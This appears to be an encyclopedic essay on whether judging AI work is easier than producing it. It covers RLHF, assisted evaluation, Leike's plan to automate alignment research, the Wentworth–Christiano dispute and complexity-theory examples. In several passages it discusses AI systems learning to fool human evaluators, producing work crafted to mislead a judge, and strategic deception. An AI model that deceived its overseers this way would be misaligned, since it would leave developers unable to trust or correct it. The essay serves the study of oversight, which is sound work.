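# Is judging easier than doing? The dispute over verification and generation in AI alignment

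## The premise and the plans that rest on it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many plans in the field rely on the verification premise, which is that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves because judging work is generally easier than producing it. Supporters say the premise holds in most of ordinary life, where people buy goods they could not make and hire experts whose jobs they could not do. Critics think it fails in the cases that matter most for safety. The two sides have argued about it since at least 2022, mostly on internet forums where alignment researchers post.

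Suppose an AI system gives a researcher at an AI company a proposal for making the company's next system safe. The proposal describes a new training method, reports experiments on smaller models and includes the code. She could not have written it herself, but she must decide whether the company should use it. If she rejects a sound proposal, the company loses some time and help. If she approves an unsound one (a false acceptance), the company trains a more powerful system using a method with a flaw nobody has noticed, and that system may write the next proposal.

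The AI system here is the generator, and the researcher is the verifier, or judge. The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard a task is to do and how hard its result is to judge. According to the premise, this gap usually exists and is wide enough to be useful: the researcher need not match the AI system at alignment research so long as she can tell whether its proposal is good. ("Hard" can mean expensive, demanding of skill or prone to error, and the people in this dispute do not always have the same one in mind.)

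### What each method asks of the judge

The basic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 training episodes.

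RLHF depends on the premise because it trains models on people's comparisons of answers. Someone who could not write a good summary of a court ruling may still be able to pick the better of two summaries. If she cannot, the training rewards whatever looks good to her. Leike wrote that the models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

Assisted evaluation is meant to delay that point by giving the human judge help from AI systems that criticise the work, explain it or argue about it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. The person then judges a series of small claims about the code base instead of the whole of it,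 and the premise has to hold for those claims. The method also needs the second model to find the bugs that matter and report them.

Researchers can apply this arrangement repeatedly. In recursive reward modelling, they also train the assistants on human feedback, then have people use those assistants to judge work that is too hard for people to judge alone. According to Leike, this works as long as a person with AI help has an advantage over an AI generator that is about as smart as the helpers. He wanted it to work long enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research with it, but did not expect it to work indefinitely.

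That last task is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. It depends on the premise most, because a company that misjudges a safety method builds its next system on the mistake, which has wider consequences than misjudging a summary.

### Leike's plan

Leike once thought people would have to solve alignment once and for all, but language models changed his mind. In the December 2022 essay, he argued that people need only build "a minimal viable product", a system aligned and capable enough to make more progress on alignment than they can. The system would then generate most of the research, and people would focus on evaluating it. On this reasoning, even a system somewhat worse than its makers at research would speed them up, because evaluating a result takes much less work than producing one.

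The plan is attractive partly because it requires so little of the system. The system does not have to be fully aligned. It does not even have to reveal every flaw it can detect in a proposal, provided people have some other way to find the flaws. It can work without an internet connection, lasting memory or long-term goals. Its makers could deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects the work does not require. The system could also be slow and expensive, because it would not have to compete with anybody's product.

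The plan can make these concessions because of a rule that Leike stated almost in passing, that people must mistrust whatever the system produces and discard it if they cannot rigorously evaluate it. The plan therefore relies on trust in the judge rather than in the AI system. If people can rigorously evaluate only a small or unimportant part of alignment research, following the rule keeps them safe but the plan delivers little. Relaxing the rule gets them more research, but of unknown quality. Leike wanted alignment research to receive closer scrutiny because it shapes the next generation of AI systems and so offers an AI system a route to power over people.

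He argued for the premise by example, drawing on formal problems in computer science, spectator sports, consumer products, employment and academic peer review. He considered these examples strong evidence, though not proof, that the premise holds for alignment research. He also named exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than establishing that a signature is genuine. He left two worries open, both relevant to the researcher with her proposal. First, work designed to mislead a judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Second, a judge who suspects that a program is dangerous cannot run it to see what happens. He conceded that rewriting such a program from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

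### The dispute, 2022 to 2026

The argument began before Leike's essay. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist in the field, published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. One was that people could not check the AI outputs they would need to rely on to prevent it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky denied that people could verify "pivotal acts" proposed by AI systems. A pivotal act is a single decisive step that ends the danger from other AI projects, and Christiano counted contributions to alignment research among the examples. He called the denial probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that it did not fit experience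 in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain."

That is a very broad claim, and Christiano offered little support for it. He said at the start of his list of disagreements that he was mostly stating them without argument. He also agreed with Yudkowsky more than the exchange suggests. He accepted that AI help does not make the alignment problem go away, and that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He was most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter alongside the AI being trained, which is the idea behind assisted evaluation. He disagreed with Yudkowsky partly about timing, because he expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research, by producing ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes, before they became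 catastrophically dangerous.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagreed with Christiano about the premise. The two debated it in a 2022 thread about AI systems doing alignment research. In December of that year, Wentworth argued against the premise in the theory of computation, where it looks most secure. In June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributed nearly all of their disagreements to their different views of the premise.

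Wentworth uses "delta" to mean a small difference in belief that, once its consequences have spread, accounts for most of the other differences between two people. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, which he considered somewhat stronger than the familiar slogan that verification is easier than generation. If verification is easy, delegation generally works. Buyers would notice bad products, so most products would be decent, and large organisations would mostly serve the people they are supposed to serve. It would also make sense to delegate alignment research to AI systems, even recursively, as in Christiano's thought experiment HCH. In HCH, a person splits a question among helpers, who split their parts among further helpers, until the pieces are small enough to answer immediately.

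Wentworth believes nearly the reverse. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed or known to look for. He expects alignment work from AI systems to be bad in the same way, because the people who delegate it do not know what to pay attention to. He put the probability that Christiano is basically right at about zero. He still thought that handing most alignment work to AI had a real chance of succeeding, though he would not expect it to usually work.

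### Whether Wentworth described Christiano correctly

Whether this summary captures Christiano's view is disputed. Wentworth said he was using his own terms and not trying to state the position as Christiano would. Several commenters on his post rejected the description. One wrote that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy or delegation fundamentally workable. The commenter gave the example of hiring, which Christiano considers difficult precisely because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. The same commenter did think that verification is typically easier than generation, and that this matters for the overall risk from AI.

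Another commenter objected that Wentworth had replaced the claim that verification is easier than generation with the claim that verification is easy. A refrigerator with hidden faults is evidence against the first claim only if noticing the faults would be harder than building a better refrigerator from scratch. This objection seems right, and it means that much of the household evidence doesn't count against what Christiano wrote. But Wentworth's practical worry remains, because the researcher with the proposal still needs to judge it well enough to act on it, even if writing it would have been harder.

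The same critic also doubted that delegation depends on the premise as heavily as Wentworth supposed. The critic assumed that AI progress will continue whatever safety researchers do, and without sudden leaps. At some stage AI systems will be twice as smart as people, and the task will be to align systems four times as smart. If people have aligned the first systems, help from those systems improves the odds. If they have not, further research by people alone is unlikely to change much, so people should delegate in both cases. The critic granted that the difficulty of verification bears on whether to work on slowing AI progress, which the argument takes as fixed. The argument also leaves out how people would find out whether the first systems were aligned, which is itself a problem of verification.

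Christiano did not reply in the thread. According to one commenter, he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after going to work for the US government. The moderator who had promoted the post at first thought the description was fairly accurate, but later conceded that promoting the post might have been a mistake.

Christiano's own 2022 list is better evidence of his position. In it he wrote that verification is easier than generation in virtually every domain, which gives Wentworth's reading some support. But two items later he added that this point, like most of the others, was not part of his central hopes or plans for alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that the belief drives most of what he thinks about AI. Wentworth's post is a good account of Wentworth's own views and of what would follow if verification were easy. It is safer to attribute to Christiano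 only the narrower claim that verifying is usually a good deal easier than generating.

### Why the question presses now

Later work has focused on automated alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay on it in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a paper on it in May 2026. Leike, who has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, was still optimistic in early 2026, expecting AI systems to do much to speed up and automate the research.

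In 2022 he was describing a system that did not exist. As of late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic say their models do part of the companies' own AI research, so how well people can judge such work is no longer a hypothetical question. The difference in difficulty between solving a task and checking the result has also become central to how companies train their models. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei called it one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works in a general sense. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a task whose results are quick to check provides one easily.

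One of Wei's examples is a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Another is a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly verify that it works. Visitors can see at once that the pages load, but they can't tell from the pages whether the code is leaking their data. A proposal for making the next AI system safe is probably more like the website than the sudoku.

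## Cheaper, less skilled or more reliable: what "easier" can mean

A sudoku is easier to check than to solve in every sense. Checking takes less time, and people who could not solve the puzzle can still check it and get the right answer. A listener at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gave the similar example of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which everyone can verify. In most other work, judging can have one of these advantages without the others. A judge may be quick but often wrong, or accurate only after a great deal of work, so two people who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether judging is "easier".

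### Three readings

"Easier" can mean that judging a piece of work takes less time or money than producing it, that someone who lacks the skill to produce the work can still judge it, or that the judge's verdicts are accurate enough to act on. The accuracy needed depends on the decision, so a verdict accurate enough for choosing a restaurant may be far too unreliable for approving a drug.

The researcher with the safety proposal needs judging to take less skill than writing, because she could not have written the proposal herself, and to be more reliable, because her company will act on her verdict. Whether judging takes fewer resources matters less to her, at least while she has only one proposal to judge.

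Commenters on Wentworth's post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gave several cases where one reading of "easier" holds and another fails. A programmer described reviewing a colleague's pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. The programmer could usually understand the finished change fairly well and approve it much faster than they could have built it. But without knowing the plan for the whole project, they often could not tell whether it was the right feature to build, and they tended to find out only after people had used it for a few months. The review was therefore quick and fairly reliable for judging what the code did, but unreliable for judging whether the company should want the feature.

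Wentworth's own example, an app whose owner pays a contractor to write part of the code, goes the other way. The owner could use formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A proof of that kind is about as reliable as a verdict can be, but Wentworth thinks that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. (He also expects a security expert to be suspicious of the assumptions behind the proof, so it is reliable only about what the specification covers.)

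Judging can also require very little skill and still be very expensive, because its cost can include the whole cost of producing the thing being judged. Another commenter listed technologies that looked good but failed after huge development efforts, including zeppelins, supersonic transport and pigeon-guided bombs. People didn't need to be aircraft designers to see that the zeppelin had failed. But they could see such failures only after engineers had built the technology and companies had put it on the market, which sometimes took decades.

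The capability reading also fails in a more ordinary case, when one programmer checks another's code. One commenter pointed out that a programmer can write a sound program using only the techniques they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose to do. Someone who writes good simple code may therefore be unable to judge clever code. A more expert colleague might check the same code quickly and correctly, in which case the other two readings hold for that colleague but the capability reading still fails.

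Whether judging is easier than doing depends on which property the judge is checking, even for one piece of work. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists work that takes little effort to verify and work that takes a lot. Checking whether code passes a specific test takes little effort, but checking whether it fulfils a specification takes a lot. A proof takes little effort to check if it is written in a formal language, but not if it is written in ordinary mathematical prose. He also counts the quality of a joke as taking little effort to verify. A judge can hardly be wrong about that, since it depends only on whether people find the joke funny. Cunningham distinguishes properties like this, which human judgement settles, from those that depend on facts in the world. Whether a safety method works is a property of the second kind.

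If "easier" means taking less effort, it is also unclear when to start counting that effort. In the discussion under Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant said there was basically no question that recognising a good encryption scheme is easier than generating one. Another asked how much work had gone into learning to recognise one. For AES, a widely used encryption standard, researchers first had to discover the kinds of attack that a good scheme must withstand. The second participant guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. Both can be right, because the first was counting the effort of judging one more scheme, while the second was counting the effort of learning to judge schemes well. Alignment researchers probably still have most of that learning to do.

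### Easier than doing, but not easy

Unlike the reliability reading, the cost and capability readings compare judging with producing. One of Wentworth's critics insisted on this difference between "easy" and "easier". A participant in the 2022 discussion made the same point, arguing that the fact that recognition "is not trivial" does not show that it is as hard as generation.

How quickly a judge works is separate from how reliable she is. Suppose a team at a company needs 1,000 hours to write a safety proposal and a judge needs ten hours to assess it. Judging takes a hundredth of the time, but that doesn't help the company if the judge approves one in ten of the flawed proposals she sees and using even one would be unacceptable. The company would be no worse off, apart from the wait, with a judge who took 2,000 hours and made no mistakes.

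A judge can miss a great deal without much harm. One commenter told Wentworth that a buyer has little time for research and just wants things that make life better. Buyers can live with most of the faults they miss in a refrigerator. The commenter suggested a more careful premise, that for many tasks people can delegate in ways that take less work to evaluate than the task would take to do themselves, "to get a result of a certain level of quality." This version is better than the slogan because it fixes the quality before comparing the work. It also explains why the answer can differ between refrigerators and safety proposals, since people need such different levels of quality from them.

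### Leike's strong and weak versions

Leike separated an absolute claim from a relative one in the same 2022 discussion. The strong version is that people without AI help can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least will not accept any bad ones. If that were true, he wrote, RLHF should in principle be enough to align a system that does alignment research. He thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, but he did not rule it out for the first systems that can do useful alignment research.

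The weak version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. Assisted evaluation is based on this claim, and Leike was generally optimistic that the approach would let people supervise superhuman alignment research.

The weak version is much easier to believe, but it only compares two abilities, and both could be poor. A team that could produce a sound proposal once in a hundred attempts, and could recognise a sound one half the time, would satisfy it. Anyone who relies on the weak version therefore needs a separate argument that the judge's verdicts are accurate enough to act on. Accuracy might be low even without deceptive AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, who adopts Leike's goal of a minimal viable product, begins with the evaluation problems that could arise even if the AI systems are not actively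 working against people.

Leike's statement of the strong version allows the judge to turn down good proposals so long as she doesn't approve bad ones. In his terms, precision (the share of accepted proposals that are good) matters much more than recall (the share of good proposals that she accepts), because developers can make up for poor recall with computing power. If the judge rejects nine out of ten good proposals, the AI system can write ten times as many. Writing more proposals doesn't fix false acceptances, because it also gives the judge more bad proposals to approve.

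### A thousand proposals

This is a demanding standard. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are good. A judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, which would be an impressive record in most fields. She accepts 45 good proposals and 95 bad ones, so only 32% of the proposals she accepts are good.

Bad proposals outnumber good ones by 19 to 1 here, so the judge accepts more bad proposals than good ones, even though she accepts only a small share of the bad ones and a large share of the good ones. In general, if a share *p* of the proposals is good, and the judge accepts a share *t* of the good ones and a share *f* of the bad ones, then the share of accepted proposals that are good is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This result depends heavily on *p*, the base rate, which the judge does not control.

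A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If a second judge with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes reviews the 140 accepted proposals, it will accept about 40 of the 45 good ones and nine or ten of the 95 bad ones, raising the share of good proposals to 81%.

| Good proposals among 1,000 | Accepted after one check | Share good | Accepted after two independent checks | Share good |
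|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 18 | 45% |
| 50 | 140 | 32% | 50 | 81% |
| 200 | 260 | 69% | 170 | 95% |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 410 | 99% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because two researchers with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. If half of the 95 bad proposals contain a flaw that neither judge can see, the second check raises the share of good proposals to only about 44%. Adding more judges of the same kind would then do little except reject more of the good proposals.

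Whether 32% or 81% is accurate enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. After one check, acting on every approval is beneficial on average only if a good proposal helps more than about twice as much as a bad one hurts. After two independent checks, it is beneficial as long as a bad proposal hurts less than about four times as much as a good one helps. That could be fine for a company choosing between ways to speed up its software, but it probably isn't for one choosing how to train its next AI system. For 99% of her approvals to be good at the original base rate, while still accepting 90% of the good proposals, the judge could approve only about one in every 2,000 bad proposals.

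Leike's trade helps somewhat. A very strict judge might accept only 10% of the good proposals and one in 1,000 of the bad ones. From the same batch, she would accept five good proposals and about one bad one, so 84% of her approvals would be good after a single check. To get 45 good proposals, as before, she would need 9,000 to choose from. All of this also assumes her error rates stay fixed, but they may change once developers train the AI system to win her approval.

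### Selection and certification

The judge in the example decides whether each proposal is good enough, but many uses of judgement require less. In selection, which RLHF uses, the judge only has to compare several pieces of work and pick the best. Certification instead means establishing that one piece of work has no flaw that matters.

Selection becomes much more useful when there is more to select from, and Cunningham uses a standard search model from economics to show how this interacts with the cost of judging. Someone has *n* ideas of unknown worth and can learn the worth of any one of them at a cost *c*. The best policy is to keep checking ideas until one is worth more than some threshold σ or none are left, and then to use the best one found. The threshold is set so that the expected gain from checking one more idea equals *c*, where the gain is the amount by which the idea exceeds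 σ, or zero if it falls below σ. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an idea is worth less than *x*, the expected value of this policy is the integral of 1 − *F*(*x*)ⁿ from zero to σ.

Suppose, for example, that each idea is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. If a check costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, and going from one idea to ten raises the expected value from 0.48 to 0.79. If a check costs 0.125, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the expected value rises only from about 0.38 to 0.50. The nine extra ideas therefore add about two and a half times as much value at the lower checking cost. This is a good argument for combining AI systems that produce ideas cheaply with cheap ways of judging them, and it depends only on the cost reading of "easier".

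It depends only on the cost reading because my example rules out error and harm. Paying *c* reveals an idea's true worth, so the judge is never wrong, and no idea is worth less than zero, so the worst choice does no damage. Neither assumption holds for the researcher. Suppose she receives ten safety proposals, drawn from a pool in which 5% are good, and can rank them perfectly. There is about a 60% chance that all ten are bad, so if she has to use one, she will probably end up with a bad proposal despite perfect selection. Certification would let her reject all ten if none is good.

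Selection is enough when even the worst option is tolerable, as it usually is with summaries or jokes. But when a company will use a safety method on a much more powerful system, someone has to certify the method or find a way to make its failure tolerable.

### Whether one hard property is enough

Critics of Wentworth's post accused him of switching between the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify and the bolder claim that all or most of the important properties are. One called this a bit of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged but otherwise arguing as though a bolder one were established.

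Wentworth denied that he needed the bolder claim. He replied that people can't outsource a system's alignment if even one property necessary for them to survive it is hard to verify. He gave three candidates: whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notions of "human" or "dead" extend to new situations as ours do. On reflection, he was also willing to endorse one version of the bolder claim. In that version, people can generally outsource the properties that are easy to verify, so achieving any important property that is hard to verify becomes the main bottleneck.

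Elsewhere in the thread, the participants argued the same point about chairs. One commenter wrote that it is easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth answered that he had often sat at a desk with his neck at an awkward angle to the screen and not noticed until it hurt, and that even then it took some examination to work out why. He agreed that people can usually outsource an object's easy-to-verify properties, but objected that these don't include everything people care about. The commenter replied that some properties are easy to verify, and that people would be more likely to die if those properties were hard to verify, so ease of verification still affects the overall risk.

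I think the logic of Wentworth's reply is sound for certification. If a proposal is safe only when ten conditions all hold, and the judge can check nine of them perfectly, she can reject every proposal that fails any of the nine. That raises the share of good proposals among those that remain, which was the point of the commenter with the chair. But she can't certify any of the remaining proposals, because each could still fail the tenth condition.

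But the reply relies heavily on the phrase "hard to verify". The critic who made the motte-and-bailey charge objected that strategic deception covers many different features, and that people can verify some of them. A third participant guessed that the critic gave testing for many kinds of deception more than a 30% chance of working, and that Wentworth gave it less than 5%. The critic's answer was closer to Wentworth's view than this suggests. The critic wrote that anyone committed to building a powerful AI should focus on the probability that it contains something fatal they can't find, and that the chance of tests being enough was pretty low. The critic was more hopeful that training might not produce much deception, which in the terms of the worked example is a hope about the base rate. The critic added that developers could study simple forms of deception to learn about more complicated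 ones, and stop building such systems if the evidence was bad. The third participant doubted that companies would stop, and concluded that the two of them did not differ much over the relative ease of verification after all.

The reply also assumes that a single failure is fatal. Another commenter thought delegation could still work if a good reviewer missed a few bugs, provided people design the whole system to tolerate errors. Leike now makes a similar argument. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models", which gives them a chance to find a mistake in one model before they build the next. If he is right, some false acceptances by the judge are tolerable. Wentworth's argument applies fully only to a system so powerful that nobody would have the chance to correct the mistake.

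### When there is too much to judge

If "easier" means "cheaper", the claim compares reviewing one piece of work with producing it, but a supervisor has to review all the work. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write and one hour to review, so one reviewer can keep up with ten programmers. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the same reviewer can keep up with only one programmer, even though reviewing a program still takes an hour.

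Something like this happened at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

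The reviewers coped mainly by looking at pull requests less closely or not at all. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to about 84%. On these figures, people commented on perhaps two-thirds more pull requests, while the number that went through without a human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, even as the total grew.

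It is not clear that the code got worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools. It is therefore good evidence that judges can run out of time even when each item remains quick to judge, but weak evidence about how that affects their accuracy.

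Other developers report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who had a lot of code to review, describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests to review and complained of low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers.

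Better submissions would not necessarily solve the problem. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with around thirty billion installations, received so many worthless AI-written security reports that in February 2026 they stopped offering rewards for reports. From March the reports became much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by curl's founder, about 15 or 16% now identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a rate as before AI, and many of the rest pointed to other bugs. But they also arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. By May the project was getting more than one a day, and the founder wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days verifying the claims, fixing the bugs and explaining them to the public.

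This limits how far Leike can trade computing power for recall. The very strict judge in the example needed 9,000 proposals instead of 1,000 to find the same number of good ones. An AI system might write the extra 8,000 overnight, but at ten hours each, judging them would take another 80,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work.

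## What the theory of computation does and does not show

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have studied problems whose solutions can be checked mechanically. Their results are the most exact support available for the premise that verification is easier than generation. Leike called this premise "a very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, but the theory supports a much narrower claim, and Wentworth used the theory to argue against the general one.

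### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

The theory deals with how the time a computer needs to answer precisely stated yes-or-no questions grows with the size of the question. P is the class of questions that some program always answers in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of questions for which every true "yes" has a short proof that a program can check within the same kind of time limit, and no supposed proof of a false "yes" passes the check. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the proof and compute the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

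A standard example is satisfiability, which Wayne, in *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, calls the quintessential problem of its type. A formula has some variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that must all hold. The question is whether any combination of values meets them all. Here is a small formula:

- A or B or C
- not A, or B
- not B, or C
- not B, or not C

Checking the solution "A and B are false, C is true" takes one reading of the four conditions. Finding it may mean trying all eight combinations, of which only this one works. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰, and a computer trying a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all, though it could still check a given solution almost instantly. Cleverer methods avoid most of this search on many formulas, but nobody has found one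 that is fast on all of them. Finding one would prove that P = NP, because satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

If P ≠ NP, there are problems for which a computer can quickly check any proposed solution, but no program can quickly find solutions in every case. The conjecture does not imply that most problems are like this. It also concerns only the hardest cases, and Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) warns against drawing conclusions from them about the cases people meet in practice. In *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that NP-complete problems might be efficiently solvable on average even if P ≠ NP. The theory does not apply to the ordinary sudoku that Wei used as an example, because it describes what happens as the grid grows, and a computer can solve a nine-by-nine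 grid in moments.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but that is not a good reason to ignore the conjecture. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson argues against a reader who thought there was no reason to prefer either side without a proof. Wentworth also believes the conjecture, though he gives P = NP a 10 to 15% chance, which he expects is higher than most of his readers would give it.

### Wentworth's counterexample

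Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the conjecture P ≠ NP is little evidence that checking is easier than solving in general. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports the claim only among problems where checking is easy.

He then gave a problem for which the order is reversed. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can print one word and stop. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will halt and halting if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

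Several commenters thought Wentworth was comparing unlike tasks. The generator only has to make one program of its own choosing, while the verifier must handle any program it is given. One commenter pointed out that a fair match for the verifier's task would be to generate every program that halts, which is also impossible. Another noted that generating usually means finding a solution to a given problem, but in Wentworth's comparison it means finding a problem that has a given solution.

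These commenters are right about the theory, but the unequal comparison describes supervision fairly well, because an AI system chooses which safety proposal to write and the researcher has to judge whatever she receives. The example is less realistic about the generator's task. Writing a program that halts is trivial because the program doesn't have to be useful, whereas a safety proposal has to be.

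Multiplication gives a cleaner example. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment. Someone given only 8,633 may have to try dividing it by 24 primes to find out whether it is the product of exactly two primes. For very large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to answer that question on an ordinary computer. But if the person who made the number also supplies the two primes, the question is easy to answer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

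Another commenter's example used a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Anyone can choose a large prime and compute its hash, but it is very difficult to tell from the hash alone whether it came from a prime. (If hashes have a fixed length, nearly every possible hash probably comes from some prime, so the commenter suggested limiting the size of the prime.) Here too, the judge's difficulty disappears if the generator reveals the prime, because the judge can then confirm that it is prime and compute its hash.

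Handwritten signatures were one of Leike's exceptions to the premise, but cryptographers designed digital signatures to be easy to check. In one common scheme, the signer publishes an exponent *e* and a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes, and keeps a second exponent *d* secret. To sign a message with hash *h*, she computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can then check that *s*ᵉ mod *N* equals *h*, but forging *s* without knowing *d* is practically impossible. P ≠ NP would not guarantee this. As *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* explains, an NP-complete problem can still have plenty of easy cases, and those would be useless for keeping secrets. The check shows only that someone with the secret exponent signed the message, so a program with a valid signature from its maker can still be full of bugs.

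### Sending unclear work back

In the prime and hash examples, the judge's task is hard only while the generator withholds something. One of Wentworth's critics raised this as the main objection to the halting example. In the theory of NP, verifying means checking a proof of the answer, but Wentworth's generator supplies a program without a proof that it halts. The judge can demand a proof, and if it is too hard to follow, she can reject both the proof and the program.

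Another commenter compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a pile twelve inches tall is easy, while deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies requires very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". The judge can ask for a taller pile instead of deciding. Likewise, if someone hands her a program that searches arithmetic for a contradiction and halts when it finds one, she can ask for a different program.

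Engineers already do this. Another participant observed that most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out. A similar restriction works for halting. A program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts, and a judge can confirm in seconds that a program has neither.

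One reply went further and argued that verifying is never harder than generating. P and NP are classes of problems, and they do not require a particular way of checking answers. If a program solves a problem, the judge can accept an empty proof and "check" it by running the program. Verifying is then no harder than generating. The argument is correct for the kind of questions in P and NP, but it is little help to someone supervising a system more capable than herself, because it assumes that she can run the solver and trust it.

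Sending work back is a better answer. The judge will reject some sound proposals, but Leike was willing to use more computing power to make up for them. The danger is work that seems clear to her but isn't. In the same thread, a defender of the halting example argued that verifying is likely to be harder than generating when there is an adversary, even an implicit one. The judge needs a method that works on every input, and the adversary looks for one on which it fails. The adversary can look for work that will fool her sense of what is clear, as well as any software she uses.

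Whether the adversary succeeds depends on the judge's rule for accepting work. If she accepts only programs that have no loops and make no calls to themselves, nobody can get her to accept one that runs forever. The definition of NP gives the same guarantee, because no supposed proof of a false answer passes the check, even if an adversary chose it. A judge who accepts whatever seems clear to her has no such guarantee. The optimists in the thread expected that if a program fooled her, someone could point out the trick and she would recognise it, but this depends on critics that find the flaws that matter.

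### Proving that nothing is wrong

Suppose a program accepts any input of up to 100 bits, and anyone can quickly test whether it misbehaves on a particular input. One bad input is enough to prove that the program has a flaw, so "this program has a flaw" is a claim of the NP type. "This program has no flaw" is a claim about all of the more than 10³⁰ possible inputs, a type that computer scientists call co-NP. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (Congdon, 2025) describes the same difference in software testing, where one failed test shows that the code is wrong, but passed tests show that it is right only if they cover every possible input.

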